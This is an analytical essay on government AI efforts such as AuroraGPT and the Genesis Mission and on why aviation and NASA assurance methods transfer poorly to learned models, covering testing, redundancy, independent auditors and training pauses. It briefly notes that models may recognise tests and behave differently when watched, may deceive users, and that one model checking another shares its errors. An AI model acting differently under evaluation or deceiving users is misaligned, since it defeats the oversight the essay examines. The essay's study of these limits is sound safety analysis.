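Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, runs Aurora, a supercomputer with 63,744 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI. Argonne planned to use it for AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science. Foster (2024), one of the project's leaders, presented plans for models with 1.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The project's third phase, for advanced scientific models, was due in 2025 or 2026. Press coverage focused on the largest size. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that scientists had started training a trillion-parameter model, using 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes.

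Argonne's team trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* calls the work a "pilot project" to develop methods that other scientists could use. Foreman (2025) presented it in a December 2025 talk, also titled *AuroraGPT*, as a toolbox for preparing scientific data, training models and evaluating them. The project's public descriptions up to then do not report a finished model close to a trillion parameters.

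By a rough calculation, training Argonne's model took about 1/250 as much computing as OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1/6,000 as much as xAI's Grok 4. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Argonne's model needed about 8 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022 and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025.

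Argonne could probably have tried to train a model the size of GPT-4 on Aurora if it had been willing to give one project most of the machine for a month or two. The slides that Foster presented assume that each of Aurora's 127,488 processor tiles can do about 180 trillion operations a second, and that training would use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, the whole machine could in principle have done the arithmetic for the 7-billion-parameter model in two and a half hours, for GPT-4 in about 27 days, and for Grok 4 in 21 months. These figures are optimistic because chips break and a small model can't keep a whole supercomputer busy.

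Argonne's project did not produce the finished trillion-parameter model that Lockwood, the critic of public AI, had hoped to see from a government supercomputer, partly because Aurora was new and in demand. Argonne opened it to researchers only in January 2025, and researchers on many other projects wanted time on it. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) mentions work on batteries, drugs and fusion. The team also had to adapt existing training software to Aurora's Intel chips. It described the project as a pilot, and by that standard the project did much of what it set out to do.

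### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Energy Department is connecting the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data in one platform and plans to use it on 26 challenges, including fusion power, the electricity grid and the digitization of old nuclear records.

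In June 2026 Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told Axios that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record. By October it had chosen 297 projects, about one for every 17 proposals. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones get $6 million to $15 million over three years.

The money comes from many sources. The table combines figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (2026). Some rows may overlap.

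| Source | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Committed as computing time, access to models and similar help |
| Energy Department, for the platform | $320 million | Awarded |
| Energy Department, for research projects | $294 million | First projects chosen in July |
| White House request for an AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
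| Senate committee's ceiling for Genesis work | $467.8 million | Waiting for a final budget |

Genesis does not appear to train frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press, the executive order asks for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models for particular fields of science. Projects under way include models for fusion experiments and the power grid. The mission relies on companies for general reasoning. July 2026 slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe the mission's models team as combining "frontier industry capability" with the department's expertise. For example, a scientist might ask a company's language model to plan an experiment, while a specialized program runs the simulation.

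The Department of Energy's website lists Google, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA among the department's partners. Anthropic is not on the list as of June 2026, although the Institute for Progress names it among the first organizations to sign agreements with the department. The most likely explanation is President Trump's order in February that agencies stop using the company's products. Relying on companies therefore has its own risk, since a fusion laboratory can lose a supplier because of that company's dispute with the Pentagon.

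The Department of Energy's public plans for security are less detailed than its plans for science. The order requires the platform to meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. In March 2026 the department was still working on its plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. LawAI wants the government to update its oversight of research that could also help someone make weapons, because AI and automated laboratories are speeding up that research.

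The most detailed safety proposal in the July slides sets four levels of risk for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that searches the literature needs a log of its actions, a spending limit and a list of approved tools. One that runs a series of simulations also needs people to review its plan and approve costly steps. An agent that repeats an established workflow must use fixed versions of its software and pass regression tests. One that controls physical equipment needs a fixed procedure, minimal access rights, independent monitoring and a kill switch. An agent gets more freedom only after evidence shows that it is reliable. The proposal sensibly adapts Los Alamos's graded rules, but it is a set of recommendations from a working meeting, and the slides don't identify anyone who would enforce it.

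### Criticism of Genesis

The Institute for Progress supports Genesis but thinks it is trying to do too much. Writing before the July awards, it noted that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26 and a general platform for scientists. It wanted the department to choose between the platform and the challenges, cut the list of challenges to a handful and set measurable targets. It also warned that private companies were far ahead in computing, money and often talent, so the department should think hard before building any new model. It thought the department might do more good by coordinating others and reducing their risks than by trying to lead.

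The mission's leaders have since added goals for quantum computing, and its consortium of companies and universities grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. In the November interview with Wilkinson, Gil argued that a broad coalition makes up for a small budget, though he was not responding directly to the institute. "Everybody can contribute", he said, while admitting that the mission was "limited by funding". He called it a ten-year effort that could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

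Gil is right that partnerships stretch the budget, and companies' contributions are worth more than five times the Senate committee's figure. But he doesn't address the institute's main complaint, because more money and partners don't settle which goals come first. The record of ASCI supports the institute, since ASCI's successful projects had clear goals and its failures took on too much. Genesis has one advantage over ASCI, because its small projects must show results within months to qualify for larger awards. A bad project could end after costing less than $1 million, compared with roughly $100 million for Blanca.

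Representative Deborah Ross welcomed Genesis but said the administration had proposed a 7 percent cut to the department's Office of Science, ended billions of dollars in grants and fired "world-class scientists", AIP reported. If that continued, Genesis could speed up the work of fewer scientists.

### Computing power and pay

The laboratories' machines are much smaller than those of AI companies. By October 2025 Amazon was running nearly 500,000 of its own AI chips for Anthropic, almost eight times the number of GPUs in Aurora. The chips are not equally fast, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Argonne is planning a machine called Solstice with Oracle and NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's announcement, Solstice would have 100,000 of the company's newer GPUs. It would be a serious AI computer, but many researchers would share it.

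The difference in spending is larger. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend at least $175 billion that year on data centers and other equipment. That is about $480 million a day, slightly more than the Senate committee proposed for Genesis for a whole year. Much of the equipment serves customers rather than training models, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending. But even if only a tenth of Alphabet's spending that year went to research, that would be more than twice what agencies and companies together have committed to Genesis.

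Pay is the other obstacle. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so most of their scientists are not on the civil-service pay scale. Even so, experienced machine-learning researchers there generally earn between $150,000 and $250,000 a year, and the laboratories cannot offer stock. According to press reports, OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, at least six times those laboratory salaries, before counting OpenAI's own salaries.

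Many people work at the laboratories for other reasons, such as unusual equipment, secure jobs or classified problems they cannot work on elsewhere. That may be enough to staff a weapons code for 20 years. But Post allows up to a year and a half for hiring, clearances and training, and a delay that long would be a serious handicap in AI, where a model can go out of date before a new employee has clearance to work on it.

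### The laboratories as testers

The laboratories have a clearer advantage in testing, because they know things that companies are not allowed to know. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but it may be unable to tell whether the answer is accurate enough to be dangerous, while NNSA's experts can.

Anthropic began working with NNSA in 2024 so that its experts could probe Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Together they then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Neither side could hand over its data, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. So NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier.

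Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had reached 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms about harmless ones, so a student asking how a reactor works should rarely trigger it.

These are good results for a first version, but the test used only a few hundred artificial prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations could easily get through 100 harmless test prompts without a mistake, yet it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. After Anthropic began running its classifier on real conversations, it found that the classifier flagged some harmless ones when nuclear weapons were in the news.

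Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any would not show that the testers' questions were thorough. NNSA's experts could answer that they know which public facts become dangerous when combined, but outsiders can't check this because the list of warning signs is not fully public.

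The arrangement still shows a division of labor that suits both sides. Anthropic provided a frontier model, which no laboratory has built, and the laboratories added knowledge that no company has. A laboratory can take part without matching a company's computers or pay, but the arrangement depends on the company's cooperation, because NNSA cannot make a developer use the classifier or even submit a model for testing.

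### A fair test of a lab-built model

The Energy Department could find out fairly cheaply whether a laboratory can build a frontier model. It could reserve most of Aurora, or later Solstice, for one or two months and ask a single team to train one general-purpose model from start to finish, using as much computing as a company had used for a published model. Before starting, the team would train small versions and publish a forecast of the large model's error, following Post and Votta's advice to predict before measuring.

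Outside testers would then compare the two models on questions neither developer had seen. If the laboratory's model scored about as well, its team would have the necessary skill, and the remaining obstacles would be money and chips, which Congress could supply. If it scored much worse with the same computing power, the laboratory would lack know-how, which a bigger machine would not provide.

The laboratory would have to train a second model a year after its first and show that it had not fallen further behind the companies' newest models, because a team can catch up once by copying published methods. It would also have to keep most of its researchers in the meantime. A separate team of professional hackers should try to steal the weights during both runs, since better security is one of the main reasons people give for putting frontier AI in a national laboratory.

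## Engineering habits that mislead when behaviour is learned

A laboratory that trained a frontier model would still have to convince people that the model was safe. Its engineers would probably start with the established methods of their professions. Five of those methods are much less useful when software learns its behaviour from data, but they can still produce reassuring results.

### Tracing requirements and measuring coverage

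American and European regulators both accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, and at level A a failure could destroy the aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that level A requires engineers to link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to lines of code and to tests. Engineers must also be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement, and a line without one counts against the team even if it works perfectly.

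Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. According to *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), a team's first tests ran only 62 percent of the statements in one file and 39 percent of the branches. Some of the code they missed was support routines that a code-generating tool had added. The team then knew which code to target with its next tests.

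Both habits work because someone wrote each line of code for a reason, and a test either runs that line or does not. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure of software certified under this family of standards. That record is impressive, but it excludes crashes like the two involving the 737 MAX, where the software did what its requirements specified.

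A neural network has very little code to trace. Suppose the chemical plant's learned valve controller multiplies its temperature and pressure readings by thousands of weights and adds up the results. A single test at a harmless 120 degrees runs every line and uses every weight. The coverage report would show 100 percent, but the engineers would still not know what the controller does at 180 degrees. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, confirms that one test case can produce complete coverage. Testers could instead record which neurons switch on or off, but a network of only 300 neurons has up to about 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations.

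Engineers also cannot trace each requirement to a particular weight, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a study of neural networks for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Zietsman quotes its conclusion that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers might be able to say that the controller closes the valve in 99.9 percent of trials with a hot reactor, but they could not identify the part of the network responsible.

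In *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of its software handbook, NASA tells managers that traditional code coverage "does not apply" to AI and that "No provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles. It recommends keeping AI out of those roles unless the right official has approved a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Yet NASA expects AI to satisfy all of its ordinary software requirements. In place of coverage, engineers must show that each component of a network affects the output, which proves that the component is connected but not that its effect is correct.

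Defenders of tracing want to extend it to the data. EASA and Daedalean developed a "W-shaped" process, which adds checks on data and training to the usual path from requirements to code and back. Engineers write requirements for the training data, record where the data came from, and have someone independent check that it represents the conditions the system will meet. For example, they could require at least 5,000 records from reactors above 170 degrees, so that an auditor could spot a shortage before an accident.

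This approach has worked for modest uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way to certify a small neural network, made by Collins Aerospace, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its advice. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. It will not initially accept learned components at the two most critical levels, A and B, and an international committee has limited the first version of its joint standard to levels C and D. The committee had planned to publish the standard in mid-2026, but Zietsman gives December as the target.

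Mathematical proof would give stronger assurance than either habit, and it has worked on small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. But according to Levy and Perl, exact proof methods become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons.

An experiment could show whether engineers should trust a new kind of coverage. Researchers could make many copies of one model, then test and repair half of them with high-coverage tests and the other half with the same number of low-coverage tests. If the high-coverage copies failed much less often on new inputs, and this held for several kinds of model, engineers would again have a reason to aim for high coverage.

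### Redundancy

Redundancy works well against wear, as in the earlier example of two valves on one pipe. The same arithmetic applies to two complete channels from sensor to valve. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. Those shared failures happen once in 10,000 demands (1/1,000 × 1/10). The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million, which is too rare to matter. A third channel helps only when the failures are independent. If both channels run identical software on identical readings, they share every software failure, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did.

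| What the channels share | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| A tenth of their failures | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All their failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If two redundant channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of those failures are shared, an engineer who assumes they fail independently will think the pair is about 100 times safer than it is.

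One remedy for software faults is to have separate teams write different programs from the same requirements and put the programs' outputs to a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), partly funded by NASA, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

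The programs were very good, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if the failures had been independent. One program failed 2,297 times and another 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice by chance alone.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They warned that they had studied only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Some advocates of voting attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused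 these critics of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They got 48 usable programs, written in three programming languages by agents from several developers. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them.

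Learned systems also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

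This problem may get worse as models improve. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, and so do models from the same developer. A lab that uses one of its models to check another therefore has a weaker backup than it may think.

The strongest evidence for voting also comes from Ron and colleagues. They let every possible group of three programs vote, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. They conclude that voting is useful even though the programs don't fail independently.

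However, the averages combine two effects. A single bad program caused more than half of the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. But about a third of the groups still failed, averaging about 416 failures each, because at least two members got the same cases wrong. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs gave 44 percent of the improvement expected if their failures had been independent, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all five.

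Redundancy can also add faults. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Comparing two programs is more useful when people can treat disagreement as an alarm. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. An AI lab could likewise have a person review every disagreement between two models. This would catch many errors, but not those where both models give the same wrong answer.

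Researchers could test whether two models fail independently by giving both the same million realistic tasks. If each failed about 1,000 times and they failed together only once or twice, engineers could safely multiply the two failure rates. About 100 joint failures would mean the models share a tenth of their failures. Such a test works only for fairly unreliable channels. For channels that each fail once in 100,000 tasks, it would take about 30 billion trials. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

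### Acceptance testing

In acceptance testing, a buyer tries a system and accepts it if it does well enough. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a short derivation gives the general rule. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, testers find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

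(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

By this rule, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total. The students' missile programs had to pass 200 tests, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent. The worst program that passed went on to fail almost 1 percent of the million cases.

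The formula applies equally to valves, written programs and learned systems, provided that the trials represent real use. Engineers can meet that condition for a valve because they know the range of temperatures and pressures it will face, but nobody knows the range of things people will type into a general-purpose model. If 20 testers write 300,000 questions, the questions will cover only what those 20 people thought to ask. Small differences in wording also matter more than engineers would expect. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial rewording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

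Criminals will search for wording that makes a model fail, so a developer can't use the failure rate on ordinary questions to predict how often an attacker will succeed. Recent models often identify a prompt as a possible test, and may behave differently when they do.

Even a representative test can take a lot of work, because someone has to decide whether each answer was a failure. At two minutes per answer, 300,000 answers would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A developer could use another model as the judge, but it might share the mistakes of the model under test. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can mean many failures, since a service with 100 million uses a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

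Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software of any kind. The Shuttle's flight software team faced the same limit and relied on its inspections and error record. Evidence about how people wrote the code is much weaker for learned systems, so engineers have to rely more on testing.

### The case for certifying a failure rate

The best response is to accept that the evidence will be statistical and build certification around it. Levy and Perl propose two steps. First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and under what range of conditions it must work. They compare this decision to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for faster travel. Testers then sample the system's behavior under those conditions, without needing to see inside the model, and certify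 it only if the highest plausible failure rate is below the permitted rate.

Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They split the allowed risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weight each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare affects 5 percent of driving and makes the system miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Scratches affect 1 percent of driving and make it miss 1 in 1,000. Noise is always present and makes it miss 1 in a million. The total is:

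(0.05 × 1/10,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) + (1 × 1/1,000,000) = 16 in a million

Scratches account for 10 of the 16, so the engineers should work on those first. A regulator could hold the developer to the total, and the public could argue about whether it was low enough.

Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA to measure such rates. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a bell curve, testers can estimate from the curve how often the wrong answer would get the highest score, even if it never did during the test. On 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from the exactly calculated failure rates by less than 1 percent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

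Sampling gives good evidence for ordinary failure rates but not for very low ones. In their braking example, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They suggest calculating the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Estimating a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, or roughly 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Fitting a bell curve to the scores reduces the number of samples needed, but the result is reliable only if the curve is accurate at its far edge, where testers almost never see data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language model scores often don't follow a bell curve, even after they are mathematically transformed.

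Cima and colleagues offer a different statistical basis: generalization bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One such bound depends on the number of training examples and the model's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. With a VC dimension of 100,000, keeping the gap below 1 percentage point would take about 12 billion examples. The largest language models have far more weights than that, so this bound gives no useful guarantee for them. The theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

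Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method and call their example a proof of concept. Even so, statistical certification makes sense for a system that has one job and faces no attacker, where one failure in 100,000 uses is acceptable, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose model that must never help anyone build a weapon.

To restore trust in acceptance testing, developers would have to show that it predicts what happens after release. Before each launch, independent testers could publish an upper limit on the rate of a particular serious failure. Auditors would then count that failure in a large random sample of real uses. If the failure rate stayed below the limit for ten models in a row, even when people were trying to cause the failure, regulators could rely on these tests much as they rely on tests of valves.

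### Certifying a frozen version

Aviation regulators certify a particular version of a system, and engineers keep that version unchanged. Zietsman describes how this works for the software tools that help certify aircraft. A tool's approval stands as long as the tool and its use stay the same. Anyone who wants to use the same tool in a new setting has to show that the setting is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, engineers work out which parts of the old evidence still hold and redo the rest.

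This works for written code because engineers can usually trace the effects of a change. For example, they can edit the valve controller's alarm message and check that nothing in the shut-off logic depends on it. Certification can also take years without wasting money, because an airliner may fly for decades.

A learned system has no such boundaries, since even a small amount of extra training can change all the weights. An update that improves a model's arithmetic might also change how it answers medical questions, and engineers cannot rule this out by looking at what changed. Commercial models are also replaced within months. At 100 realistic trials a day, field testing would take more than eight years to reach 300,000 trials, and the certified model would be long out of date by then.

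Freezing the model does not solve the problem, because the world around it keeps changing. If the chemical plant buys a stronger catalyst, a controller trained on the old one will add too much, even though its weights have not changed. NASA therefore tells projects to monitor for this drift and to decide in advance when to retrain. Freezing the model also gives attackers more time to find its weaknesses, and its operators cannot fix them without losing the certificate.

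Regulators have started by keeping the approved systems simple. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change in use, from "learning" systems, which do, and its first approvals cover only learned ones. That suits an altitude adviser, since the best altitude for a given weight and wind changes little from year to year.

Another option is to certify kinds of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI file a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and the level of performance that would require a new review. Levy and Perl would repeat their sampling after every important update and apply the same limit. A computer can do most of this work, so it might take days instead of years.

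Repeated testing can also mislead. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fail slightly more often than the limit allows, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 percent. Cima and colleagues similarly warn that evaluating many models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer controls the process carefully. A certifier would need fresh tests for each version and a record of every failed attempt.

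Freezing a version would make sense again if updates proved predictable. To test this, developers could predict before each update which tasks it would change, and outside testers could then check thousands of tasks it was supposed to leave alone. If serious new failures on those tasks stayed rarer than the certificate's limit over a long series of updates, certifiers could retest only the affected parts, as they do with written code.

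### Treating schedule charts as control

In 1957 the US Navy's Special Projects Office was developing Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its staff created a planning method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique). Planners list every task and the tasks that must come before it, then estimate the shortest, most likely and longest time each could take. PERT averages the three, counting the most likely one four times. If a valve could arrive in 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst, the planners would allow (4 + 4 × 6 + 14)/6, or 7 weeks. They then find the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, because any delay there will delay the whole project.

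The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky studied the Polaris program and disputed the popular view that PERT was the reason for its success. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), he argued that PERT had protected the program from outside interference as much as it had helped to manage it. In a separate essay, he went further and wrote that PERT had "nothing directly to do with the technical success" of Polaris. The office's engineers stopped resisting PERT once they realized that the admiral in charge wanted "the facade, not the substance". According to a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), the computers and colorful charts won the office money and priority and kept auditors away. Sapolsky thought it hardly mattered for this purpose whether parts of the system "functioned or even existed".

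PERT's defenders have a practical case. Booz Allen's *How PERT Transformed Project Management* describes a program with about a quarter of a million components and too many contractors for anyone to keep track of. The consulting firm worked on the program, so it has an interest in the story, but the difficulty was real. Sapolsky's evidence shows that Polaris succeeded without much help from PERT, but not that PERT would be useless to people who took it seriously. Engwall's *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (2012) returned to the question 40 years after Sapolsky's book, partly because Engwall thought the study deserved more credit.

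Schedule charts such as PERT help when people have done similar tasks before. A frontier AI program could use one to plan its buildings, chips and power supply. But these charts require work to move forward from one task to the next, and training a model often sends people back to earlier tasks. If testers find in the last month that a model deceives its users, the team may have to change the training data, train again and repeat every test. Nobody can say how many rounds this will take, and a PERT chart cannot represent an open-ended loop.

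A chart can also record that a safety test is finished without showing whether the result was good, so managers who see it marked complete may feel in control of a model that nobody understands.

Sapolsky's account suggests a further danger for a public AI program. Polaris gained from keeping outsiders away because they were mostly auditors and budget officials, and the engineers knew how to judge a missile. In an AI program, outsiders might be the only people free to say that a model was unsafe, and the program could use an impressive chart to avoid their questions.

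Managers could earn trust in such charts by publishing the dates they expect and their confidence in each one. The chart would be informative if about 90 percent of the safety tasks they gave a 90 percent chance of finishing on time did so. Outsiders should also count how often a failed safety test moved a release date. If tests often failed but the date never moved, the chart would not be controlling the release schedule.

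## Engineering habits that carry over, and how they must change

Requirements tracing, code coverage and frozen versions all assume that engineers can specify correct behavior in advance. Some of the agencies' other habits depend much less on that assumption. An independent tester can find a fault that no requirement mentions, and an official can halt a launch over a seal that nobody fully understands. AI companies and researchers have begun to try these other habits on frontier models.

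### Testers with their own budget

Besides their own budget and boss, independent testers need enough time with a product, and AI testers often get very little. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. That month the Financial Times reported that some outside testers were getting only days. A tester of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. *Moonshot Safety* proposes 60 business days, about four times what METR had.

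Developers control more than the schedule. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders usually get inside information through private contracts, and that developers can influence what a test covers and whether anyone publishes the result. They want standard terms, so that companies can't seek out lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Nuclear regulation offers a model for funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the budget and the companies can't choose their inspectors.

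Because AI models change often, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Software would monitor the model for changes, and auditors would return after a new release or a serious incident. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that puts evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this proposal on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

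Access alone may not achieve much. In September 2026 Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, since they would make testing mandatory and let the government block a model.

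Evaluators who work among a company's staff may also start to think like them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant, partly for this reason. An AI testing program has probably become a formality if it keeps finding serious flaws but no release is ever delayed because of them.

### Authority to stop

A useful power to stop belongs to a named person, and the halt lasts until engineers have fixed something specific, as NASA's did after the Apollo 1 fire. In November 2026 Anthropic did something similar before any accident, postponing pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, and that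 no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's big training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continued, so the company could keep improving its methods during the delay.

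The same group found that a set waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model for AI research, would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
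|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two sets of figures is not independent confirmation. They also point out that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two", far more than these waits deliver. Research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

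However, the three-day delay is a poor measure of Anthropic's pause, which was meant to improve security. Weights can't be stolen before they exist, so six weeks of security work before training could be worth much more than the delay suggests. Outsiders could judge this if Anthropic published what it had planned to fix by January and what it had fixed.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of stop on the day Amodei announced the delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely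 words. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

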